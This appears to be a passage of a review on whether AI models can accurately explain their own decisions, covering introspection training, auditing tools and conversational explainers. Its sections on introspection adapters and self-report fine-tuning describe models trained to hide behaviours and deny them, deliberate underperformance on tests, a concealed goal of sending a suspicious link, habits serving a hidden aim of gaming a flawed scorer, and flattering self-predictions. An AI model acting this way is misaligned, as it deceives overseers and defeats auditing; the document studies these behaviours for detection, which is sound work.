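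The objection is stronger against single examples. In their main experiment, Mayne, Kang and colleagues recorded only one answer to each question, so a reversal in one traffic dilemma could be chance, although that is less likely when two models reverse in the same direction. In another dilemma with equal numbers of victims, GPT-5.2 explained that its choice was arbitrary. If that was true, a different choice next time would fit the explanation. To check this, researchers would have to repeat the question many times and see whether the choices were evenly split.

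### Explaining without a record

Herrewijnen and colleagues also argue that a model has no information about how it reached its decision. The same process produces both the answer and the explanation, and it keeps no separate record of what it did. They think self-explanations are unlikely to come from genuine introspection.

This is right in that a language model has nothing like XPLAIN's record of its design, but a model can explain its decision correctly without one. If it tends to give great weight to how long employees have been in their jobs, the same tendency may lead it to mention this in an explanation. The activations at earlier words also hold some traces of the decision, which remain available while the model writes. Models' own explanations do slightly better than borrowed ones, which shows that they contain some information specific to the model. It doesn't show whether that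 information comes from those activations or from a tendency that affects both the decision and the explanation.

People also give reasons without a reliable record of what caused their choices. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, describes an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They favoured the pair on the far right, but nobody gave its position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered. In a later experiment that Rastogi cites, people chose a photograph of a face and researchers handed them a different one. At most 26% noticed, and the rest gave reasons for a choice they had not made. Psychologists call such invented but sincere explanations confabulation.

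The stockings experiment resembles Turpin's, in which the position of the right answer influenced models' answers, but the models gave other reasons for them. The comparison shows that a fluent, relevant reason is not evidence that the person or model giving it has access to the real cause, but it does not show that people and models go wrong in the same way.

Nisbett and Wilson also suggested judging such reports by comparing them with an observer's. They argued that people often explain their own behaviour using common beliefs about causes, and so do no better than an observer who shares those beliefs. Models' own explanations were slightly better than those of other models. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues think the advantage is probably small because of how models are trained. Training to predict text rewards knowledge of the outside world, and later training rewards good answers, but neither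 normally rewards a model for correctly predicting what it would do in another conversation.

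## Training language models to report why they act

Researchers can fine-tune a language model to describe itself correctly, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, here questions about the model paired with the right answers. But the right answers are hard to know. Trainers can check that 36 + 59 = 95, but they can't look up why a particular model refused a particular customer. If they reward the explanations they find convincing, the model learns to write plausible explanations, whether or not they are true.

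To get correct explanations for training, some researchers measure what happens inside a model or plant a behaviour in it themselves. Others compare a model's statements about itself with what it does, or train it to admit simple mistakes in the hope that it will become honest about other things too.

### Predictions that anyone can check

A model's answers about what it would do are the easiest to check, because researchers can run the model and see. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models questions such as whether the next number they would give in a sequence was even or odd, without letting them write the number first. Training on such questions raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o from 32.6% to 49.4% on new kinds of prompt.

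The researchers then trained a second model to predict the first model's behaviour, using the same number and mix of examples. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour about 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o predicted it, even though GPT-4o is the more capable model. If only the examples mattered, GPT-4o should have done at least as well. Comparing a model's predictions about itself with those of another model trained to predict it has since become the usual test of privileged access.

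Binder and colleagues point out that a model could pass this test by working out its answer internally and then checking whether that answer is even. This requires no knowledge of why the model would give that answer. The trained models also failed at questions about longer outputs, such as a story they would write.

### Answers measured inside the model

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, took their right answers from experiments on a network's internal states. Let q be a question about a model M, and T(M, q) the result of the experiment that answers it. Training reduces this quantity:

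L = −E[ log p(T(M, q) | q) ]

Here p is the probability that the explaining model assigns to the correct answer, and E is the average over all questions. The better the model predicts the experiments' results, the lower L becomes.

The first task was to describe the kind of text that activates a given feature. The second was to predict what would happen to an answer if researchers patched in an activation from a different sentence. The third used multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "Hint: B" at the end, and the model had to predict how the answer would change without the hint. The researchers trained a copy of the model to explain the original, and a model from another family to do the same.

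| Task | Model explained | Copy of the same model | Model from another family | Without this training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describing features (score out of 100) | Llama-3.1-8B | 76.2 | 70.3 | 40.1 |
| Predicting the effect of a patch (exactly right) | Qwen3-8B | 64.0% | 54.1% | 5.0% |
| Predicting the effect of removing a hint (exactly right) | Qwen3-8B | 83.4% | 58.1% | 8.9% |

The hint task comes closest to a why-explanation. If removing "Hint: B" changes the answer from B to A, the hint explains why the model answered B rather than A. Before training, Qwen3-8B predicted a change in only 8.6% of cases, although its answer changed in about half. It failed to report the kind of influence that Turpin's models also left out of their reasoning.

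Models also needed fewer examples to learn about themselves than about other models. With 0.8% of the training features, Llama-3.1-8B reached 71% of its final score for describing its own features, while Qwen3-8B, describing the same features, reached 35% of its own, lower final score.

However, two close relatives of Llama-3.1-8B described its features as well as it did, with scores of 77.0 and 77.1. Li, Guo and colleagues attribute success on this task to the similarity between the activations of the describing model and those of the model it describes. Models that represent things in nearly the same way therefore share the advantage.

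The training answers also limit what a model can learn. Researchers can observe directly whether removing a hint changed an answer, but the feature descriptions came from an automated method that makes mistakes. And because fine-tuning changes the copy, the copy learns to explain the original model rather than the fine-tuned one.

### Preferences planted at random

Instead of finding out why a model makes its choices, researchers can supply the reason. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, trained GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters. Macbeth, for example, always chose between two flats that differed in five attributes, such as size and ceiling height. The researchers drew a random weight from −100 to +100 for each attribute, and Macbeth preferred the option with the higher total:

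U = Σ wᵢ aᵢ

Here aᵢ is the option's value for attribute i, on a common scale, and wᵢ is Macbeth's weight for that attribute. Suppose his weights are 60 for size and −30 for natural light. A large, dark flat with a size of 1 and light of 0.2 scores 60 − 6 = 54. A small, bright one with a size of 0.4 and light of 0.9 scores 24 − 27 = −3. Macbeth chooses the large, dark flat. The training examples include his choice but not his weights.

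Because the weights were random, the models could not guess them from common sense. Macbeth, for example, was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. After 50 examples per character, the models' choices closely followed the planted weights. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models how heavily they weighed each attribute. The reported weights correlated with the weights behind the models' choices at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. When the original models, which had no planted preferences, answered the same questions, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01.

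The researchers then trained the models for the first time to report their weights, using correct reports for half of the characters. This raised the correlations for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75. The training also made the models more accurate about preferences that nobody had planted, so it taught them more than how to recite planted numbers.

A model's report may be correct without coming from the process it describes. Fine-tuning might give a model both the habit of choosing large flats and a separate stored fact that Macbeth likes large flats. *Can LLMs Introspect?* notes that Plunkett and colleagues left this possibility open. A report based on the stored fact might stay the same even if the habit changed.

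Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, looked for a shared cause. They trained Qwen3-32B on similar choices and never on reports. The model learned to make the choices long before it could report how it made them. Early in training, its choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the planted weights, but its reports had a correlation of only 0.25 with its choices. Later in training, these figures were 0.92 and 0.83.

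The researchers then trained small add-ons for new characters on top of both stages, producing 32 models with accurate reports and 32 without. For each model, they measured which parts of the add-on mattered for choosing and which for reporting. The average similarity was 0.34 for the accurate models and 0.08 for the others, where 1 means the same parts mattered in the same proportions. In the accurate models, the same layer mattered most for both tasks. This is good evidence that accurate reports and choices partly share a cause, although a similarity of 0.34 means that much of the computation differs.

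Where a preference is stored in the network seems to affect how well the model can report it. A 40-layer Qwen model reported its preferences poorly when training could change every layer, but much better when training could change only the first 10, 15 or 20. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that a preference has to be stored early enough for the parts that put things into words to use it.

### One adapter for many planted behaviours

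Random weights test one narrow kind of decision. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, planted hundreds of different behaviours, such as mentioning tidal pools in any context or adding mistakes when asked to correct spelling. They then trained a single adapter, a small set of extra weights that can be attached to a model, to make each altered model describe its own behaviour:

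1. Make many copies of Llama-3.3-70B and fine-tune each to show a known behaviour.
2. Ask the copies about their unusual behaviour, and train one adapter across all of them to produce the correct description for each.
3. Use the adapter on copies held back from step 2, have another language model score its reports for accuracy, and train it to prefer the accurate ones.
4. Attach the finished adapter to a model whose behaviour is unknown, and ask.

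Every copy gets the same adapter and questions, so if the differences between the reports match the differences between the copies, the information must come from the copies' own weights.

The researchers tested the adapter on AuditBench, a set of 56 models trained to have hidden behaviours and to deny them. An AI investigator identified the behaviour 59% of the time with the adapter and 53% of the time with the next-best tool. The adapter produced at least one correct description for 50 of the 56 models. In another test, models had learned to answer encrypted harmful requests but otherwise behave normally. For seven of nine such models, at least one of the adapter's reports revealed that the model would answer harmful requests, but no report mentioned the encryption.

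The adapter seems mainly to bring out information that is already available. In a smaller model, adding one fixed list of numbers to the activations of a single layer more than doubled the rate of correct reports.

It also reports behaviours that a model does not have. When attached to the original Llama model, it often described behaviours from its own training examples. It reported deliberate underperformance on tests in 33.0% of responses for two models that did this, and in 15.8% for similar models that did not. At these rates, if one model in ten deliberately underperformed, fewer than a fifth of such reports would come from a model that did.

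The model's report can also be wrong when someone else writes the first words of its reply. A misleading opening can replace a correct report with a false one. Even a neutral opening can make the unaltered model describe a behaviour it lacks, although this error also occurs without the adapter. An auditor can therefore use the reports to decide what to test, but cannot treat them as findings.

### Rewarding agreement between statements and behaviour

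Planting tells researchers the right answer only for behaviours they thought of. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*, instead check a model's statements against its own behaviour. The model answers a question about how it behaves, x′, with an explanation e. In a separate conversation, it responds to an ordinary request x with a behaviour y. A scoring function φ measures how well e predicts y, and training minimises

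L = −E[ φ(e, y) ], with e ~ p(e | x′) and y ~ p(y | x)

The score can improve in two ways. Explanation training changes the statement to fit the behaviour, and behaviour training changes the behaviour to fit the statement. A setting λ between 0 and 1 mixes them:

L = λ L(behaviour) + (1 − λ) L(explanation)

Suppose a bank's model reports that it refuses every customer who has used over 90% of their credit limit, but it approves some of them. Training the model to explain its decisions accurately would correct the report, whereas training its behaviour to match the report would make it refuse them all. Only the explanation training would help an auditor who wants to know how the bank has been deciding.

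The method is easiest to follow with coins. The researchers trained a model to imitate 100 imaginary coins, each with its own probability of heads, and then asked it to state the probability for a coin. If the model produces 7 heads and 3 tails and states a probability b, the score is

φ = 7 ln b + 3 ln(1 − b)

This gives about −6.1 for b = 0.7 and −6.9 for b = 0.5, so the training rewards the more accurate statement even though no one supplies the true value.

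The researchers used R² to measure how closely the stated probabilities matched the model's flips. An R² of 1 means a perfect match, and always stating the average would give 0. For the 40 coins in this training, R² rose from −0.23 to 0.65. For ten coins left out of the training, it reached 0.64, about as high as for a model given the true probabilities of the other 90 coins.

Rules about refusing requests are harder to score. A language model played several jurors with different ethical theories and judged, as each one, whether a response followed the stated rule. Vague rules tend to divide the jurors. Another AI system used the rules to write requests that the model ought to refuse. After explanation training, the model refused 92% of them, up from 36%, and still complied with 99% of the requests its rules allowed. The Normalized Simulatability Gain, the measure Mayne, Kang and colleagues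 used, rose from −0.09 to 0.81.

Behaviour training made the model safer without making it better at describing itself. The success rate of harmful requests fell from 15% to 0.5%, but the gain in predictability was −0.29. The model also refused 10% of harmless requests.

Without safeguards, the models tended to settle on rules such as "be safe", which are consistent with almost any behavior. To prevent this, the researchers asked for specific conditions and added further rewards. Testing a refusal rule also requires both requests the model refuses and requests it answers. Qwen3-8B rarely refused anything, so the training had little to test its refusal rules against. Even a rule that predicts every refusal may not describe what causes them, just as a factory robot's actions can coincide with a warning lamp it does not respond to.

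### Explanations that followed a change in behaviour

Training a model to explain itself can change the behaviour it is supposed to explain. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) found that, under certain conditions, the model's explanations change to match its new behaviour, even though it was trained on explanations of its old behaviour.

They recorded how Qwen3-8B's answers changed when they removed a hint, and trained the model on explanations of these changes. A second part of the objective kept its behaviour close to the original:

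L = E[ −log p(e | q) ] + λ · KL(original behaviour ‖ current behaviour)

The first term rewards the model for answering the question q with the recorded explanation e. The second term grows as the model's answers differ more from the original model's.

Some answers changed anyway. For example, the original model might have answered A with a hint and B without it, while the trained model answered B both times. On test questions where the old and new behaviour required different explanations, and the trained model's explanation matched one of the two, it matched the new behaviour 79% of the time. The figure was 82% for moral judgements about online posts and 63% for refusals that depended on who the user claimed to be. Without the second term, the explanations matched the old behaviour better.

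The effect also appeared when the explanations came from another model. Llama's explanations agreed with Qwen's in only 53% of cases, yet a Qwen model trained entirely on Llama's explanations still described itself better than it described Llama, though its accuracy was 69% instead of 88%. In another experiment, the researchers scrambled some of the training explanations and found that the effect appeared only when at least about 70% of the explanations agreed with the model's current behaviour.

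Patching suggests that the explanations depend on the same activations as the answers. The effects of a patch on the answer and on the explanation correlated at 0.89 across positions in the network, compared with 0.53 for the model trained without the second term. This is the best evidence so far that training can tie an explanation to the behaviour it describes, but each model learned to explain only one kind of cue.

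### Learning to admit mistakes

A model may be able to give the right explanation and still withhold it. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations about school-level facts. In half of them the model gave a wrong answer, and in all of them it then said truthfully whether its answer was correct. They call this self-report fine-tuning.

They tested it on much longer tasks with a secret instruction. In one, the model had to tutor a user and also send them a suspicious link, which it was told to keep confidential. When asked afterwards whether it had a hidden goal, the original model always denied it. The fine-tuned model nearly always admitted it and almost never confessed to a goal it had not been given. Its F1 score, which combines the share of hidden goals it admitted with the share of its admissions that were true, was 0.98, against 0 for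 the original. Follow-up questions brought out between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task.

This result is impressive for so little training, and it carried over to a very different setting. But the secret instruction was still in the text the model was processing, so the model could repeat it without knowing anything about its internal states. Li, Phuong and Tan found that the model confessed to what it had been told to do whether or not it had followed the instruction. The experiment therefore shows that the model became more honest about instructions it knew, but not that it could report a goal acquired in training, which no text in the conversation would mention.

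### The dispute over privileged access

Barez and colleagues list privileged access among the core hypotheses of research on networks' internal mechanisms. The results for self-prediction, patches and hints support it, since models trained to report on themselves did better than other models given the same training. But *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of such systems, calls the evidence mixed. It cites a 2025 study by Song and colleagues, who asked models whether sentences were grammatical. A model's judgements matched its own probabilities for the sentences no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

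Critics attribute the positive results to similarity, because models are better at predicting models that resemble them, and a model resembles itself most. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic accepts that models have an advantage and attributes it to their access to their own learned abstractions, but he does not think these results show that a model is aware of its own processing. The scores of Llama-3.1-8B's close relatives fit this interpretation well.

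*Can LLMs Introspect?* sets a stricter standard, under which a model introspects only if it represents something about its own states, such as that it reached an answer by guessing. Using its own activations is not enough, because a model does that even when it classifies a film review. The paper also shows that some apparent successes need no privileged access. In one earlier experiment, a Llama model had to predict labels that researchers had computed from its activations. A simple classifier given only the input did as well or better.

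The most direct evidence against self-knowledge comes from models without special training. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models from six companies to predict their own behaviour in nine evaluations, for example how often they would abandon a correct answer when a user objected. The table shows how well the predictions correlated with the measured rates.

| What the model received | Whose behaviour it had to predict | Average correlation |
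|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | Its own | 0.04 |
| The exact test questions | Its own | 0.24 |
| The exact test questions | That of capable AI agents in general | 0.28 |

Asking about AI agents in general thus worked at least as well as asking the model about itself. The models' predictions about themselves also correlated almost as strongly with other models' behaviour (0.25) as with their own (0.27). The most capable models were not detectably better at this. But the models gave more flattering answers about themselves, with estimates of harmful behaviour 15 percentage points lower than for AI agents in general.

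Blandfort and Pawar also fine-tuned four models on records of the models' own behaviour. The models got better at the kind of question they had practised, but the training changed their behaviour, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before it. This seems to contradict the finding that explanations follow changed behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar suggest a way to reconcile the two findings. While a model processes a prompt, its activations contain information about the answer it is about to give, and training can connect a report to that information. But no single conversation contains information about how often the model gives in across hundreds of them.

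Nobody has tested this idea, but it fits most of the results. Models did well at predicting the effect of removing a hint from the question they were answering. The results on planted preferences also fit, because the model uses such a preference in every choice. The evidence therefore supports a limited kind of privileged access, in which training lets a model describe some of its own computation better than an unrelated model can. It does not support assuming that an untrained model's account of itself is better informed than an outside observer's.

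### A tendency or the reason for one act

A model's description of what it tends to do can be true while its explanation of one decision is false. Suppose a customer was refused credit because of her postcode. "I refused you because you had used 92% of your limit" would then be false, even if "I give great weight to unused credit" were true of the model in general.

| Training | What the model learns to report | What this describes |
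|---|---|---|
| Feature descriptions | What activates part of the network | Neither a tendency nor an act |
| Patches and hints | What would change a particular answer | A single act |
| Planted weights | How much each attribute counts | A tendency |
| Introspection adapters | An unusual behaviour | A tendency |
| Self-CTRL | A probability or a rule | A tendency |
| Self-report fine-tuning | Whether an answer was true | A single act, but not its cause |

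A precise description of a model's tendencies can sometimes explain a single act. Macbeth's large, dark flat scored 57 points more than the small, bright one. Its size contributed 60 × (1 − 0.4) = 36 of those points, and its lack of light contributed −30 × (0.2 − 0.9) = 21. So "mainly because it is larger" is a good explanation of his choice, provided the model really decides by adding up these weights. A statement such as "the model cares about safety" is too vague for this calculation.

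Knowing a model's habits may not reveal the purpose behind them. Shenoy and colleagues tested their adapter on a Llama model with 52 habits that all served the hidden aim of getting high scores from a flawed scoring program. With the adapter, the model acknowledged 16 of the habits, up from two without it, but never mentioned the aim. The adapter's training data described behaviours but not the motive that connected them.

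Training on hints does address single acts, but the question already includes the suspected cause: "If the hint were removed, how would the answer change?" A customer who was refused could ask a model trained this way whether a different postcode would have led to approval. If she only asks why she was refused, the model has to identify the postcode as a possible cause on its own, and this training does not teach it to do that.

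## Explaining through conversation with a person

A system that gives one fixed answer to a customer who was refused credit has to guess what she is comparing the refusal with, what she already knows about credit and whether she has understood the answer. In a conversation, it can ask her or find out from how she responds.

*Explanations as Dialogues* (Mathur and Desai, 2026) uses invented scenarios, based on earlier research, to illustrate how a correct answer can fail to help. Kimi, a student, gets the same kind of algebra problem wrong three times, and each time her AI tutor tells her to subtract 3 from both sides and divide by 2. Her arithmetic is fine, but she is confused about which term to isolate first. A human tutor would have asked what she thought went wrong. Margaret, who is 72, asks a health app why it wants her to see a doctor, and it replies with her fatigue frequency, average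 blood pressure and adherence score. The figures are accurate, but they confuse her, and she doesn't mention them at her next appointment.

### Repairing an explanation that failed

Expert systems researchers were already working on this problem in the 1980s. In 1989, Johanna Moore and William Swartout proposed a "reactive" approach, in which a system explains something, waits for the person's reaction and responds to it. To do this, the system needs a record of what each part of its explanation was meant to achieve. Paris describes how this worked in the program that gave advice on Lisp code.

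The program planned each explanation from a goal for the user, such as getting her to replace `setq` with `setf`, and then searched a library of strategies. Each strategy listed its intended effect, when it applied, an essential part and sometimes optional parts. In the strategy for recommending an action, only the recommendation was essential, while persuading the user and teaching her how to do it were optional, so the program began with the recommendation alone.

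If the user asked why, the program adopted the goal of persuading her. It searched its design history for the purposes that the replacement served and found six, ranging from applying this one change to improving the user's whole program. It preferred those it knew the user shared, and chose the most specific of them. She had asked for a program that was easier to maintain, so it gave that as the reason for the change. It could also use a purpose she had never mentioned, but it then recorded this as an assumption, because the researchers did not expect its model of the user to be complete.

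The record was most useful when an explanation failed. In the project's sample dialogue, the user asks what a generalized variable is, gets a definition and types "Huh?". The program looks up what it was trying to explain and finds that it has already used a definition, so it gives examples instead. Without the record, it might have repeated the definition, as Kimi's tutor repeated its instructions.

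However, "Huh?" shows only that the explanation failed, not why. An example may help someone who found a definition too abstract, but it may not correct a false belief. The method also depends on the person noticing that she hasn't understood.

### Rules for an explanatory dialogue

The philosopher Douglas Walton proposed a model in which the conversation shifts from explaining to examining, so that the participants can check whether the explanation was understood. Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *A Grounded Interaction Protocol for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, objected that such models were idealised and lacked support from real conversations. They collected 398 explanatory dialogues from interviews, chatbot conversations, online question sessions and Supreme Court transcripts, labelled the parts of each and derived a protocol from the patterns.

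Under this protocol, the explainer responds to a question with either an explanation or a request for clarification. The questioner can then acknowledge the explanation, ask for more or dispute it. A dispute starts an argument, after which the conversation can return to the explanation. People argued like this in most of the conversations between humans, but hardly ever with chatbots.

The researchers tested the protocol with *Ticket to Ride*, a game in which players compete to build railway routes. A program predicted an opponent's plans from their moves and eye movements, and an assistant explained the predictions to the player by chat. In one exchange, the assistant said the opponent would probably build from Pittsburgh to Houston, because they kept looking at that route. The player objected that the opponent was going to El Paso, and the assistant agreed and revised its prediction.

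Of 101 dialogues with 14 players, 96 followed the protocol. In the other five, people combined moves that the protocol allows only one after another. A hidden person wrote the assistant's replies and deliberately kept to the rules, which makes the result less impressive. It shows that people's questions and objections fit the protocol, but not that the players understood the explanations. The protocol also drops Walton's examination stage and treats an acknowledgement as a sign of understanding, although someone who has misunderstood may also reply "OK".

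### How a conversational explainer works

Modern conversational explainers let people use methods such as counterfactual search and feature attribution by asking questions in ordinary language. An early example is TalkToModel, which Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2022) present in *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*. One of their examples concerns a model that predicts diabetes:

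1. **Parse the question.** A user asks what the model predicts for patients over 30, and what it would predict if their body mass index (BMI) were 10 points higher. A language model translates this into a short program that selects the patients, changes their BMI and requests predictions.
2. **Choose a method.** This question needs only predictions. If the user asks which features matter most, TalkToModel tries several explanation methods and selects the one that most accurately reflects the model.
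3. **Run it on the model.** The share of these patients with a prediction of diabetes rises from 53.2% to 69.9%.
4. **Word the result.** The reply gives both figures and states that they apply to patients over 30.
5. **Take the follow-up.** The user asks how important BMI is "on the over thirty group". TalkToModel can retrieve the selection it used before, and replies that BMI has an average rank of 2.86 among the eight features.

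Parsing was the weak point. On three datasets, the best version produced exactly the right program for 64% to 77% of test questions, but for only 24% to 51% of questions that needed a combination of operations missing from its training examples. TalkToModel also prevents the language model from writing anything ungrammatical, so a misread question still produces a program that runs, and the user may get a correct answer to a question she didn't ask. Restating the selection in the reply gives her a chance to notice the mistake, as MYCIN did by printing its interpretation of each WHY.

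Newer systems use a general language model that can call ready-made functions. *Explainability Assistant* (2026) does this for models of energy consumption, instead of using a specially designed query language as TalkToModel does. It argues that structured function calls make the choice of method more predictable than chains of prompts do.

Suppose the refused customer asks such a system, "Would it help if I paid off some of my card?" The language model calls a function that reruns the bank's network with lower balances. The rerun shows that the network would have approved her at 70% of her limit, and the language model puts this into a sentence. If she then asks about the age of her account, it calls the function again with an older account and her actual balance. The language model has to choose the right experiment and report the result correctly, but it doesn't need any insight into the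 network. This makes its answer easier to check than a self-explanation.

*SimXAI* (2026) reports that people performed significantly better on tasks, and rated the interaction more highly, when a language model that could call functions replaced the conversational part of an older explainer. The language model's replies usually preserved the information that the functions returned, but it can still make things up. Even an accurate reply will mislead the user if the function's output misrepresents the model being explained. Developers therefore have to check both how well the explanation method reflects that model and how well the reply reflects the method's result.

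### Why a correct answer may not correct a mistake

People can draw false conclusions from a correct explanation. For *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people without training in machine learning about a neural network that scored applications for a higher credit-card limit. An applicant called Alex had scored 31. The participants studied three explanations of his score, one at a time, and answered the same four questions about each. None of the explanations contained all four answers.

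| Explanation | What it shows | What participants wrongly inferred from it | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature importance | How much each feature raised or lowered Alex's score | Whether increasing a feature would raise his score | 4 of 9 |
| Counterfactual | The smallest changes that would raise his score to 50 | Which features had mattered most for his score of 31 | 7 of 9 |
| Response curves | How his score would change as one feature varied | Which features had mattered most for his score of 31 | 9 of 9 |

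Participants generally understood what each explanation showed. When an explanation didn't contain the answer, they rarely noticed and made assumptions about how it worked. One participant reasoned that because three features had contributed negatively, their values must be low and Alex should increase them. But a high value can also lower a score, as a large number of recent loans might.

Xuan and colleagues call such explanations "leaky". An explanation simplifies by leaving out how somebody produced it, but people need those details to judge what else they can infer from it.

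The researchers then showed the participants all three explanations, which together contained the answers to every question. Many participants relied on their favourite explanation and used the others to confirm what they already believed. One had judged the features' importance from the response curves. The feature-importance chart seemed to match this judgment, and the participant took that as proof that the curves showed importance.

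An ordinary conversational explainer didn't reliably correct the mistakes either. It gave participants the right kind of explanation for each question but didn't tell them why their earlier inference was wrong. After reading about feature importance, one participant still preferred to judge importance from the curves, because the curves also showed what would happen if a value changed.

The researchers therefore built Explanation Navigator, which first checks whether the explanation on the screen can answer the user's question. If it can't, the system explains why and presents one that can. Suppose someone looking at a response curve asks which feature matters most. The system replies that the curve comes from varying one feature while keeping the others fixed, so it shows how the score responds to that feature but not how much the feature contributed to the current score. Then it shows the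 feature-importance chart. The system makes these checks using the researchers' notes, which cover each method's purpose, workings and limits, including mistakes that came up in the interviews.

### The trial with 316 people

Xuan and colleagues tested the system online with 316 people, each of whom saw either feature-importance charts or response curves. One group received only the explanation and a short note on what it showed. A second group could also use a chatbot that pointed out questions that couldn't be answered from the explanation. A third group used the full Navigator, which did the same and then supplied a suitable explanation. People with a chatbot had to ask at least five questions about each of two applicants.

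The researchers then took the chatbots away and asked everyone ten questions about two new applicants. The correct answer to six of them was "cannot tell from this explanation". The table shows how often people recognised this.

| Help during practice | Feature importance | Response curves |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation and short note | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot that pointed out limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
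| Full Explanation Navigator | 65.7% | 60.6% |

The full system beat the short note by 37 percentage points for feature importance and 44 for response curves, and it beat the chatbot that only pointed out limits by 16 and 26 points. All four differences were statistically significant. The Navigator group also did about 13 points better than the short-note group on the four questions that the explanation did answer, so people had not simply learned to choose "cannot tell" every time.

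A second explanation helped people recognise the limits of the first. The researchers suggest that the contrast between the two makes those limits clearer. This fits earlier research on misconceptions, which found that people give up a false belief more readily when the correction comes with a better alternative.

Part of the gain over the short note may come from practice, since people with the Navigator spent about 16 minutes on the study and people with only the note spent about 10. Practice can't explain much of the advantage over the other chatbot, whose users spent almost as long. The trial did not include an ordinary conversational explainer, so the evidence that such systems fail to correct mistakes comes only from the nine interviews. The full system also failed to recognise more than a third of the unanswerable questions.

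A language model classified 77.5% of the questions people asked the two chatbots as unanswerable from the explanation on the screen. The exact figure is uncertain because the model may have misclassified some questions, but it suggests that people routinely want to know more than a single explanation contains.

### Conversation and performance

A conversation takes more effort than reading prepared answers, so it should offer some benefit. *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026) reports a preliminary experiment in which 42 people predicted bicycle rentals with the help of a model. The researchers had deliberately trained the model on too little data, so it made errors such as predicting more rentals in strong wind. All participants saw charts of how each feature affected the predictions. Some could also question a language-model assistant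 about the charts, while others could read a fixed list of questions and answers. The researchers then removed both kinds of help and tested everyone on new cases.

| Measure | Conversation | Fixed answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers about how the model worked | 50% | 47% |
| Correct answers about where it went wrong | 34% | 31% |
| Average error in predicted rentals | 100.7 | 97.9 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Kruschel and colleagues do not expect a larger sample to change this much, because the observed differences were small. But with only 42 participants, those differences are uncertain, so a moderate benefit remains possible. Participants also made only modest use of the available help.

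The fixed answers were a strong alternative to conversation because the researchers had based them on common questions from an earlier test. When people's questions are predictable, good prewritten answers may work just as well.

Overall, the participants predicted rentals better than the flawed model, whose average error was 120.6. This doesn't show that either kind of help worked, because the study had no group without help, and participants had practised with feedback and could use their own knowledge of weather and cycling.

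### Human-sounding reasons and trust

People can come to trust a conversational system without learning anything from it about how it works. In *Automated Rationale Generation* (2019), Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues built a system that produced only rationales. They had 60 people play *Frogger*, in which a frog has to cross a busy road and a river, and say aloud why they made each move. They then trained a neural network on more than 2,000 of these remarks to generate a reason for a given move in a given game position. For a move to the right, one version generated the reason that being nearer the centre left more time to react to cars.

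In a study, 128 participants said these rationales gave them more confidence in the character's ability than remarks picked at random from the collection, seemed more human, justified the moves better and helped them more to understand why the character had acted. Random remarks are a weak comparison, because they often mention things that are not on the screen. The more revealing result is that people felt the network's reasons helped them understand moves made by human players, even though the network had no information about why the players had made them.

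The researchers also compared two versions of the network, one that received only the 7-by-7 area around the frog and one that received the whole board. When asked which version made them more confident in the agent, 48 people chose the whole-board version and 15 chose the other. Many thought the whole-board version's rationales showed more planning. However, the researchers had found that a game-playing program could do well with only a limited view around the frog. If the whole-board version attributed such a program's move to a log outside that view, the explanation would be false, but people might find it more convincing.

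Current language models make it harder to tell a rationale from a true explanation. In another scenario from Mathur and Desai, a travel assistant tells a man called David that it recommended a park because he mentioned travelling with a child and liking the outdoors. Those remarks may have led to the recommendation, or the assistant may have picked them afterwards to justify it. David can't tell which, and the explanation is more persuasive either way because it refers to his own words.

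### Giving up a correct answer

People can trust a system too much even when its explanations come from real experiments on the model. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025), 306 people judged whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy. They first decided on their own, and could then change their answers after seeing advice from an AI system that was right 70% of the time.

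One group received only the advice. A second group also had a dashboard with five explanation methods, including feature importance and counterfactuals. Three more groups used the same methods through a chatbot. Two of the chatbots offered a menu of questions, and one of them also compared the AI's reasons with those the participant had given. The third ran on GPT-4, a language model from 2023, and let participants ask anything.

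| Explanations | Kept a correct answer when the AI was wrong | Switched to the AI's answer when it was right and they were wrong | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 35% | 62% |
| Dashboard | 29% | 50% | 65% |
| Menu chatbot | 23% | 60% | 67% |
| Menu chatbot with comparison | 26% | 52% | 64% |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 11% | 48% | 63% |

Every form of explanation made people significantly more likely to abandon a correct answer for the AI's wrong one. The GPT-4 chatbot had the strongest effect, significantly stronger than the dashboard's. Only the menu chatbot without the comparison significantly increased how often people accepted the AI's correct advice. The gains and losses largely cancelled out, and final accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

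People who used GPT-4 took 62 minutes on average, compared with 34 for those who used the dashboard, but the features they named as most important matched the AI's own ranking less closely than in any other group that received explanations. He and colleagues treat this match as a measure of understanding. The measure is imperfect because participants named the features that had influenced their own decisions, so someone who understood the AI but disagreed with it would score poorly.

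The paper's abstract states that the conversational interface led to better understanding and more trust than the dashboard, but the statistical tests found no significant difference in either.

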